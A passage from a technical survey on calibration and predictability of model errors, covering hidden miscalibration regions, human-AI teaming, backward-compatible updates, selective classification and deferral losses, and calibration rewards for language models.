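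Language models seem to be further from that state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for groups of inputs on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without deciding in advance what the groups should be. Their program learns to place inputs close together if the model errs on them in the same direction, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. They applied it to 12 base models, which had no training beyond text prediction, on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions exceeded overall calibration error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models, perhaps because larger models improve faster in some subjects than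 in others.

Using these patterns to correct confidence region by region reduced calibration error in both kinds of region and did no harm elsewhere. Standard methods that use only the confidence score often made well-calibrated cases worse. The gap was smaller in the other 30 combinations, and chat models might give different results because their training tends to change their calibration.

Some error patterns need no search because they depend on something any user can see, such as the language of a question. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the calibration error of Meta's LLaMA3 averages 4.6% on English inputs and 23.1% on inputs in other languages.

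The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also reveal errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows this for Qwen3-8B, starting with a confidence score already corrected by topic. Among answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1%, close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. Yet when the model had weighed several plausible options in its reasoning, its answers were right only 50.0% of the time, and the rest were right 90.6% of the time. The second group had just 53 answers and the first had fewer, but the percentages are close to the 90% and 50% in the second worked example.

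Fedorova and colleagues then corrected the score for features of the reasoning as well as for topic, using questions such as whether the reasoning expresses doubt or revises an earlier claim. On four benchmarks, the Brier score fell by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone. They didn't change the answering model, so its accuracy stayed the same. They prove that adding a group can help only if it provides information about errors that the existing groups don't, and show that even this doesn't guarantee an improvement. Each correction needs labelled examples from the kind of task it will be used on, and every corrected score worked best on the benchmark it came from.

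### Where the argument fails

An observer may have information that the developer lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained elsewhere to read X-rays. The hospital's doctors also know each patient's history, so they may foresee errthat no correction based on the X-ray alone could remove. The developer could improve the model if the hospital shared the histories, but without them even the best-trained model could make errors that the doctors foresee.

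Extra information also changes what users need from a model's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a rational person who relies on calibrated confidence will always make worse decisions than necessary. It proposes multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence, so that the AI's confidence is right on average both when the person feels sure and when they don't.

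*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people. In each round of a card game, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, then saw an AI's probability and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for all the main groups, but the researchers biased which cards people saw so that in one group the AI's confidence and the participants' confidence were poorly aligned. When their first guess was poor, people in that group had a probability of switching to the best guess at least 0.15 lower than people in the other groups.

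Part of that gap could come from the biased cards. The cleaner test kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI to the participants' confidence. This raised the rate of best guesses by about 0.02, but the evidence of improvement was weak for people whose first guess had been poor. This kind of multicalibration may help, but the measured benefit so far is small.

Systems that hand difficult cases to a person face the same obstacle. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that the component that decides whether the model or the person answers must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each does better. When the person relies on information the system cannot observe, this component will usually make some mistakes that training cannot remove. Deferral losses, which are used to train the component, have the same limit.

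The theorem also depends on the task. If there are only two possible answers and the model's answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, the developer can switch to the other one. For an essay, a computer program or a question with thousands of possible answers, the same forecast doesn't identify a better answer. The developer can lower the model's stated confidence at once but may need new training data to correct the answers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this training will preserve the model's other abilities. Some tasks also don't provide a self-entropy estimate to compare a forecast against. Gollakota and colleagues mention image segmentation, where a model outlines objects in a picture and may benefit from a separate output that forecasts the quality of the outline. The theorem also doesn't address how easily a person can check an answer, and training for that can itself reduce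 accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax.

Finally, the model may be unable to incorporate the correction. A rule such as "give 0.9 on short inputs" is an addition to the model, and a developer who must use a simple type of model may not be able to add it. For instance, if the model separates "yes" from "no" with a straight line, moving the line to fix one group can create errors in another. The case for sacrificing accuracy to make errors predictable rests largely on models of this kind.

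### Training for the team instead of the model

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should sometimes accept a less accurate model if people can work with it better. They study a user who sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the task alone. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the task alone subtracts λ for the effort, and the user gets it right with probability a.

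If the user trusts the model's confidence h, accepting its answer has an expected value of h − (1 − h)β, or (1 + β)h − β. Solving the task themselves has an expected value of (1 + β)a − β − λ, so accepting is at least as good when h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). In the main experiments, the user never errs (a = 1), the penalty for effort is λ = 0.5 and the penalty for a mistake is β = 1, so the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. When the model's confidence is below 0.75, the user ignores its answer, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. A model with limited capacity might therefore do better to give up accuracy on the cases where it is unsure and become more accurate and more confident on the others.

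Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected utility and compared them with models trained in the usual way. Their tests included MIMIC, a set of hospital records used to predict deaths; FICO, a set of credit records; and Scenario1, a synthetic problem designed to show the effect. Expected utility is calculated from the probability the model gave to the true answer, while empirical utility counts the rewards and penalties the team would actually have received.

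| Data and type of model | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, linear | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| MIMIC, neural network | 0.881 → 0.880 | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 |
| FICO, linear | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.725 → 0.481 | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 |
| Scenario1, linear | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

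On MIMIC, the new objective barely reduced accuracy and raised expected utility, but the team's actual rewards fell. On FICO, the model learned to have low confidence in every prediction, so the user solved every case alone, which always earns exactly 0.5. Expected utility rose slightly, but the team's actual reward fell from the roughly 0.575 it had earned with the original model's help.

The formula for expected utility explains much of the mismatch. Above the threshold, the score rises in a straight line with the probability given to the true answer, so it is not a proper scoring rule, although Bansal and colleagues hold that it encourages calibrated confidence. If a recommendation is right 80% of the time, stating 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average, less than the 0.5 for leaving the case to the user. Stating 1.0 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60, although the user accepts the same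 recommendation either way. A model can therefore raise its score by overstating its confidence. On MIMIC, the linear model's expected utility had been 0.106 below its empirical utility, and after training the gap was 0.005, as one would expect if the model had started to state probabilities close to 0 or 1.

To check whether poor optimisation was to blame, Bansal and colleagues cut each data set down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, but the mismatch remained. When they searched for the highest empirical utility instead, they gained 0.068 on Scenario1, but on the four real data sets the change on new cases ranged from −0.016 to +0.007. Scenario1 shows that sacrificing accuracy can help a team whose model has limited capacity, but the real data give little sign that this happens often. All these experiments used a formula in place of a human user.

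*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) simulates a more realistic user, who keeps to their own judgement when confident. When unsure, the user is more likely to take the AI's advice if it usually agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about. Training therefore has to balance agreeing with users, which earns their trust, against giving better answers on hard cases, without which that trust is no use. On a test with photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, a model trained in the usual way was right 69.9% of the time, and the user and model as a team were right 69.1% of the time. A single model trained for the team was less accurate, at 65.0%, but raised the team's accuracy to 70.9%.

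Amin and colleagues then trained two specialist models, one to agree with people on images where people are confident and one to be right on images where people are not, and used whichever model was more confident on each image. The pair was right 82.6% of the time and the team 75.1%. So the loss of accuracy came from training one model to do both jobs, as expected from the argument about limited capacity. The researchers had also stopped training early, when the models reached roughly human accuracy, to leave room for the person to contribute. A fully trained single model might have had less conflict between the two jobs.

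### Updates that break what users have learned

Accuracy can also conflict with predictability when a developer replaces a model that people already know. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version with 98% accuracy that makes its errors on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor will now accept wrong advice about patients for whom the system used to be reliable.

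The payoffs from their user study show how large the damage can be. Workers on a crowdsourcing site judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. A worker who knows exactly which 20% of objects the AI gets wrong accepts its advice on the other 80% and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If an update reduces the errors to 15%, but they all fall within the 80% where the worker has learned to trust the AI, the average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents until the worker notices.

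In the study, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If it did, the team performed worse than it would have with the old AI, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors. The errors in this game followed simple rules, such as "blue and square", and workers received feedback after every decision. A doctor would learn a new pattern more slowly, since a patient's outcome may take weeks to appear.

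Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Ordinary training does little to preserve it. When they trained the old model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across three prediction tasks. On the task where compatibility was 0.40, the new model failed on 60% of the cases the old model had gotten right, even though it was better overall at ranking patients by their risk of death.

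Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, making it L + λ_c·D, where L is the ordinary loss, D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ_c sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the cost of effort above). Those examples therefore count 1 + λ_c times, and all the others count once. Two alternatives that trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated. As the penalty grew, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more. Part of the conflict between accuracy and predictability is therefore avoidable, but beyond that, sparing users from having to learn a new set of errors means accepting lower accuracy.

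Updates to language models cause similar problems. *MUSCLE* (2024) counts negative flips, meaning answers that were right before an update and wrong after it, and finds rates above 60% in some cases. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better. They were also frequent on summarisation, because the score is continuous and even a small drop can count as a flip. Training a small add-on to make the new model more compatible with the old one reduced the flips and kept most of the gain in performance.

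Without such training, users would need a warning about which correct answers an update has made wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when the model runs improve forecasts of these "negative flips". According to its title, none did so universally. A team that changes models may therefore have to rerun its own test cases to find out which of its old expectations still hold.

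## Training classifiers to abstain or hand over

If a model declines the cases it is likely to get wrong, its users have much less to learn about where it fails. Researchers have studied this since the 1950s, mostly with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A developer can train an ordinary classifier and then have it decline the inputs on which it is least confident, or can build abstention into the training loss. The second approach has seldom been clearly better, and much of its advantage came from more accurate answers rather than better choices about which inputs to decline. Related methods train a system to hand cases to a particular person or model, which can make the combined system more accurate without making its remaining errors easier to foresee.

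### When to abstain

C. K. Chow gave the basic rule for when to abstain in 1957, in work on character recognition, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. If the classifier's best answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer only when 1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as an extra laboratory test, c is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.9.

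Some values of c make the classifier treat every input the same way. If c is 0, abstaining carries no penalty, so the classifier gains nothing by answering. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so the classifier should never abstain when c is above 0.5.

A selective classifier puts the rule into practice. It consists of an ordinary classifier, a score for each input and a threshold, and it answers only when the score reaches the threshold. The simplest score is the softmax response, the highest of the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. (Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.)

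Developers who can't put a figure on c can set the coverage or a maximum error rate instead. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that screens loan applications. The bank can set the coverage according to how many applications its staff have time to review, or set a maximum error rate and see how many applications are left for the staff. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a threshold that keeps a neural network's error rate below a set limit with high probability, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts.

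Chow's rule requires the true value of p, which a trained classifier only estimates. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes an argument by Cortes and colleagues that thresholding is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. The model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every input shows why. "Yes" was right on 90% of short inputs and 30% of long ones, but a threshold on a constant score accepts either all inputs or none. A separately trained rule with access to input length would decline the long inputs, and the model would be right on 90% of the rest. This is the main argument for training abstention instead of adding it afterwards.

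### Losses that include abstention

Chow's costs are hard to train on directly. They jump between 0, c and 1, so a small change in the network's outputs usually leaves them unchanged and gives training no direction. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Many of these losses give the network an extra output for abstention. The one closest to Chow's rule, which Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020, is

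L = −log q_y − (1 − c) log q_a,

where q_y is the probability given to the correct class, q_a is the probability given to abstaining, and all the outputs add up to 1. The term −log q_y pushes probability towards the correct class. The term −(1 − c) log q_a pushes it towards abstention on every example, and pushes harder when abstaining is cheap. Over many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the true class probabilities and 1 − c. The abstention output is then the largest exactly when 1 − c exceeds the probability of every class, as Chow's rule requires. With c = 0.3 and two classes that have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41, and the network abstains.

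Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, wanted a network that could learn from data with many wrong labels. The loss of their Deep Abstaining Classifier is

L = (1 − a)H + α log(1/(1 − a)).

Here a is the probability of abstaining, H is the ordinary loss on the real classes after their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the size of the penalty for abstaining. The factor (1 − a) reduces the loss on a hard example when the network abstains, while the term with α adds a penalty that grows as a approaches 1. For a given H, the total loss is lowest at a = 1 − α/H if H is larger than α, and at a = 0 otherwise. With ten classes and α = 0.5, an image on which the network can only guess has an H of about 2.3, so the best a is about 0.78. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 90%,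 H is about 0.1 and the best a is 0.

If α is close to zero, the network can remove its whole loss by abstaining on everything, and it then stops learning. If α is larger than H on every example, the network never abstains. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that with any fixed α, even an intermediate one, the network ends up abstaining on everything or on nothing if training runs long enough. Networks eventually memorise their training examples, even those with random labels, so H keeps falling until it drops below α. In their experiments with fixed values, abstention fell steeply whenever they lowered the learning rate, the size of each training step. They therefore train without abstention for 20 passes through the data, then set α low and raise it gradually. This prevents the network from abstaining on everything, but it can still eventually stop abstaining, so they choose when to end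 training by checking performance on separate data.

They tested the method by putting a smudge on 10% of their training images and giving those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on nearly all smudged images and on few others. In a harder version, they randomised the labels of every monkey picture. The trained network abstained on about 80% of monkeys in new pictures. An ordinary network often labelled them as something else with more than 90% confidence, so a confidence threshold would have let those answers through. A person can learn a rule such as "it abstains on monkeys", and so can foresee this kind of abstention before the model runs.

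Deep Gamblers, a method from 2019, treats classification as a bet. The network divides its stake among the classes and a reserve, and the loss is

L = −log(s_y + r/o),

where s_y is the stake on the correct class, r is the reserve and o is the payoff for a winning bet. A stake on the correct class counts in full, while the reserve counts for only 1/o of its value but does so whichever class is correct. If the favoured class is right with probability p and no other class stands out, the best reserve is r = (1 − p) × o/(o − 1), up to a maximum of 1. With o = 2, the network keeps 0.4 in reserve when p is 0.8 and everything when p is 0.5 or less.

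Some values of the payoff o also make the reserve useless. If o is 1 or less, holding everything in reserve gives the lowest loss on every input. If o is larger than the number of classes, the network gets a lower loss by spreading the reserve evenly over the classes, so it never abstains. On a yes-or-no task, this leaves only values between 1 and 2.

Self-Adaptive Training doesn't need a price. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the loss

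L = −t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_a,

where p_y is the probability of the labelled class, p_a is the probability of abstaining and t measures how well the network has been predicting that label. At first t is 1, which gives the ordinary loss. After a warm-up period, t becomes a running average of the probabilities that the network has given to the label. If they stay low, t falls and the loss pushes towards abstention on that example.

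SelectiveNet, also from 2019, sets a target for coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), it was the first method to change a network's architecture for selective classification. One output classifies the input, another decides whether to accept it, and the loss is the average error on accepted inputs plus λ × max(0, target − coverage)². If λ is too small, the network can reduce its loss by accepting only the easiest inputs. With a target of 80%, cutting coverage to 50% adds only 0.09 to the loss if λ = 1, but 9 if λ = 100. A third output classifies every input, accepted or not, so that the shared layers keep learning from the hard ones. The developer has to train a new network for each target, whereas one Deep Gamblers network works at every level of coverage.

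### Comparison with a simple threshold

The papers that introduced these losses reported better results than thresholding an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the error rate on the images each network classified.

| Coverage | Ordinary network with threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
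|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

Self-Adaptive Training and Deep Gamblers slightly improved full-coverage accuracy here, which accounts for much of their advantage. At 90% coverage, the ordinary network answers 2.60% of all images wrongly, and the network trained with Self-Adaptive Training answers 1.74% wrongly. That is a gap of 0.86 percentage points, but the gap was already 0.74 points when both networks answered everything. The ordinary network would have got about 42% of the images it declined wrong, compared with 43% for Self-Adaptive Training. The 43% is a slightly better result than it looks, because that network had fewer errors to find.

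Larger tests have been less favourable. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, at seven levels of coverage. An ensemble of separately trained networks, with a threshold on their average softmax response, had the best average results. A single ordinary network with a threshold came second. Most differences were not statistically significant, and at every level of coverage at least nine methods were indistinguishable from the ensemble. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet were each significantly worse than the leading methods at least once.

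The benchmark also gives some indication of full-coverage accuracy. At 99% coverage a classifier can decline only one case in a hundred, so its error rate depends almost entirely on how accurately it classifies. On two-class tasks, Deep Gamblers' error rate at this coverage averaged 0.62 times the error rate from always guessing the more common class, compared with 0.49 times for the ordinary network. The Deep Gamblers loss seems to have made the classifier less accurate on these tasks, perhaps because the usable range of o is so narrow.

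Pugnana and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Feng and colleagues to keep the networks trained with these losses but threshold their softmax response instead of using their abstention scores. If this works as well or better, the training has mainly improved the classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for language models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They found that the advantage of trained abstention over a strong external confidence score came from better answers.

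Training abstention separately may be better than training it together with the classifier. Mao and colleagues first train a classifier, then hold it fixed and train only the abstention score. On three image datasets, this consistently gave a lower loss than training both at once.

### The limit set by full-coverage accuracy

Rabanser and Papernot ask how far abstention could raise accuracy if a classifier accepted all its right answers before any wrong one. Let a be its accuracy when it answers every input, and let c be its coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers. If c is no larger than a, the classifier can accept only right answers and be 100% accurate. If c is larger, it must also accept wrong answers, so its accuracy is at most a/c. A classifier with 80% accuracy at full coverage can therefore reach at most 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%, at 90% coverage.

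Real classifiers fall below this limit. In the set of ten answers with graded confidences, six of them right, accuracy was 80% at 50% coverage. It would have been 100% if every right answer had ranked above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot show that the shortfall is at most the sum of five terms.

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent noise | The input doesn't determine the correct label | Cleaner or repeated labels |
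| Limited model | The classifier is too simple for the task | A larger or better-trained model |
| Ranking error | The score puts wrong answers above right ones | Ensembles, or scores that use more information about each case |
| Small samples | The developer chooses and tests the threshold on few examples | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and changed data | Training stops short of the best solution, or new inputs differ from the training data | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

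The terms interact, so a developer can't always attribute a shortfall to just one of them. A larger model, for instance, may both classify and rank better.

Rescaling a classifier's confidence hardly changes the gap. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, the classifier accepts the same cases at each level of coverage. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the raw outputs by the same number, which can occasionally change the order when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.58 and 0.51, and dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes these to 0.41 and 0.43. Such swaps require an unusual combination of outputs. Sorting scores into a few bins can even widen the gap, because it gives the same score to cases that the original scores told apart.

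A score can reorder cases only if it uses information that the original confidence left out. An ensemble provides some, because its members disagree more on some inputs than on others. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the gap slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict each classifier's errors from its internal features. This network improved considerably on the confidence of the ordinary and temperature-scaled networks, but hardly at all on that of the ensemble or of Self-Adaptive Training. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses scores based on likelihood ratios and reports that they outperform existing scores even when the data change.

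A more accurate model can have a smaller gap without ordering its answers any better, because it has less room to fall short. In a limited test with language models, Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 10.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.2 for the larger. If a model with accuracy a ordered its answers at random, its average gap would be −a ln a, which is 30.8 points for the smaller model and 21.9 for the larger. The actual gaps were 35% and 37% of these figures. On a set of science questions, both models' gaps were about 35% of their random-ordering figures. Relative to random ordering, the larger model's confidence was no better at picking out its errors.

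On the hardest quarter of MMLU questions, those with the least agreement between people and language models, the smaller model's average gap was 31.6 points. Random ordering gives an average gap of at most 36.8 points at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use there.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every abstention, no matter who handles the case next. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, the system hands the case to a particular expert, either a person or another model, who may also be wrong. The loss is 1 if whoever answers is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the system should hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. For example, it should hand over when the classifier has a 90% chance of being right and the expert has a 95% chance, but not when the chances are 55% and 50%.

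This loss also jumps between 0 and 1, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising it directly is computationally intractable for most types of model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, describe how Mozannar and Sontag solved this in 2020 with a joint loss for the classifier and the expert. For a single expert, the loss on an example is

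L = −log q_y − e log q_d,

where q_d is the output for deferring and e is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 if not. It has the same form as their loss for abstention, except that e replaces the fixed weight 1 − c. Over many similar inputs, e averages to the expert's accuracy, so the best outputs are proportional to the class probabilities and that accuracy. The largest output then indicates the right decision.

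The outputs must add up to 1, so any probability given to an expert is taken from the classes or the other experts. When one expert is right on an example, the push on the correct class is proportional to 1 − 2q_y, where q_y is the probability given to that class. Training therefore lowers q_y whenever it exceeds 0.5, even if the label is beyond doubt. With eight experts who are all right, training lowers q_y whenever it exceeds 1/9. The loss also changes the network more on examples that many experts get right, which may not be the most useful examples for training the classifier.

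In 2022 Narasimhan and colleagues reported that joint training can underfit the classifier, so that it learns the task less well than it would alone. They proposed a correction applied after training, and in 2024 Liu and colleagues proposed one applied during training. A 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues showed that underfitting can occur even when the added experts are redundant. Their remedy credits only the highest-scoring correct expert on each example. Montreuil and colleagues point out that this lowers the scores of the other correct experts. In a synthetic test, a specialist in rare cases was never chosen on examples that other experts also got right.

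Montreuil and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks. Their loss trains the class probabilities in the ordinary way and separately trains a prediction of whether each expert will be right. The system compares the highest class probability with the highest expert probability. They tested this decoupled loss against earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts who mostly duplicated one another. In the table, classifier accuracy is measured at full coverage, and system accuracy includes the cases handed to experts.

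| Training loss | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Joint loss | 90.2% | 87.2% | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| Credit for one expert | 88.8% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Separate yes-or-no loss for every class and expert | 87.5% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Credit for any acceptable choice | 10.5% | 10.5% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
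| Decoupled loss | 90.9% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

Underfitting explains only part of the damage from the joint loss. With 32 experts, the classifier loses 3.6 percentage points but the system loses 19.6, so most of the harm comes from handing over the wrong cases. The loss that gives credit for any acceptable choice appears to produce a system that hands over every image, the opposite extreme from never abstaining. Its classifier is no better than guessing, and the system's accuracy is the same for any number of experts. This happens because the loss doesn't reward a good classifier more than a tolerable expert.

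The differences were much smaller with real people. Montreuil and colleagues took a pretrained network, kept its internal layers fixed and used human annotators' recorded answers as the experts. The classifier's accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the 89% it achieved alone, except with the loss that gives credit for any acceptable choice. System accuracy ranged from about 95% to 96%. Severe underfitting therefore seems to depend on training the whole network on the deferral loss and on having many overlapping experts.

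A two-stage method removes the risk. The developer trains the classifier first, freezes it, and then trains only the component that decides whether the classifier or an expert answers. The second stage can't change full-coverage accuracy, but the classifier can't learn to specialise in cases that the experts find hard. With the decoupled loss, this limitation had little effect on system accuracy on a set of clothing images. Two-stage training and training two separate networks at once gave almost the same accuracy, both about 95.5%, while a single network with shared layers reached about 95.9%.

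Two-stage training is also the natural choice for language models, which are expensive to retrain. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) adds that developers often receive only a finished model, because its training data were private. The paper also addresses the imbalance that arises when a few experts are best for most inputs and the others are seldom chosen. An expert may be a larger model that costs more to run. The two-stage losses in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) let the penalty for each handover depend on the input and the correct answer, so a developer can count both mistakes and expense. In the tests by Montreuil and colleagues, raising the penalty for consulting experts increased the share of cases the classifier kept from 77% to 94%, while its own accuracy stayed at about 92%.

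### Errors that remain

Abstention makes failures foreseeable by setting them apart, but it can remove information that would have helped a user judge the remaining answers. If the model with graded confidences answers only the five questions it rated 0.8, the user knows that about one in five answers is wrong but cannot tell which, because all five have the same confidence. The AUROC on the answers given therefore falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

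A threshold also offers little protection against unfamiliar inputs. Pugnana and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, all of which they should have declined. No method declined every picture on every data set. The best one, an ensemble scored by disagreement, answered an average of 15% of the pictures with a coverage target of 70%, and 46% with a target of 99%. On real data, most methods declined a disproportionate share of the rarer class. At 70% coverage, the rarer class made up less than half its usual share of the accepted cases for 11 of the 18 methods. A user who judged the classifier by its accepted answers would see few examples of the rarer class and learn little about how it fails on them.

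When a classifier can defer to an expert, its decision to answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. It should keep a case on which it has a 55% chance of success if the expert has only a 50% chance, and hand over a case on which it has a 90% chance if the expert has 95%. A user who assumed that every kept case was safe would rely on the answer in the first case without knowing that it had a 45% risk of error. Even a perfect deferral rule has this problem, because it can minimise the team's errors without anyone knowing where they fall.

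The system could show the user the estimated chance that whoever answers is right, but the loss used in training affects whether that number is meaningful. With the joint loss, a classifier that is 90% likely to be right gives its answer an output of 0.5 if there is one expert with 80% accuracy, because 0.9/(1 + 0.8) = 0.5. With eight such experts, the output falls to 0.12. The developer can recover the 90% by rescaling the class outputs to add up to 1. The decoupled loss gives that probability directly, along with a separate estimate for each expert, so the user can see when a case the classifier keeps is risky, even if no expert is likely to do better.

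## Rewarding language models for honest confidence

A classifier gives every class a probability, so a developer can read its confidence from those probabilities. A language model that reasons before answering has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so the probabilities of the words greatly overstate the chance that the answer is right. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for stating an accurate number. Some natural choices of reward give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Researchers have used better-designed rewards to make models much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy, though the warning of a likely error comes only after the model has answered.

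### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does best by guessing every time. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

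One proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and score answers so that a right one earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, and it teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold.

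### A reward for both accuracy and honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask for the number itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q. The reward is

R = s − (q − s)²,

where s is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

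The squared penalty is a Brier score, so its average is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success. The average of s is p, and subtracting the penalty leaves an expected reward of p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to be accurate. An honest answer with an 80% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance has 0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so it never beats an honest attempt.

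RLCR is closely related to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed. If the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low values more common, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, then on average a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², exactly as in RLCR. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that every reward of this kind that never favours a wrong answer is some average over thresholds, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

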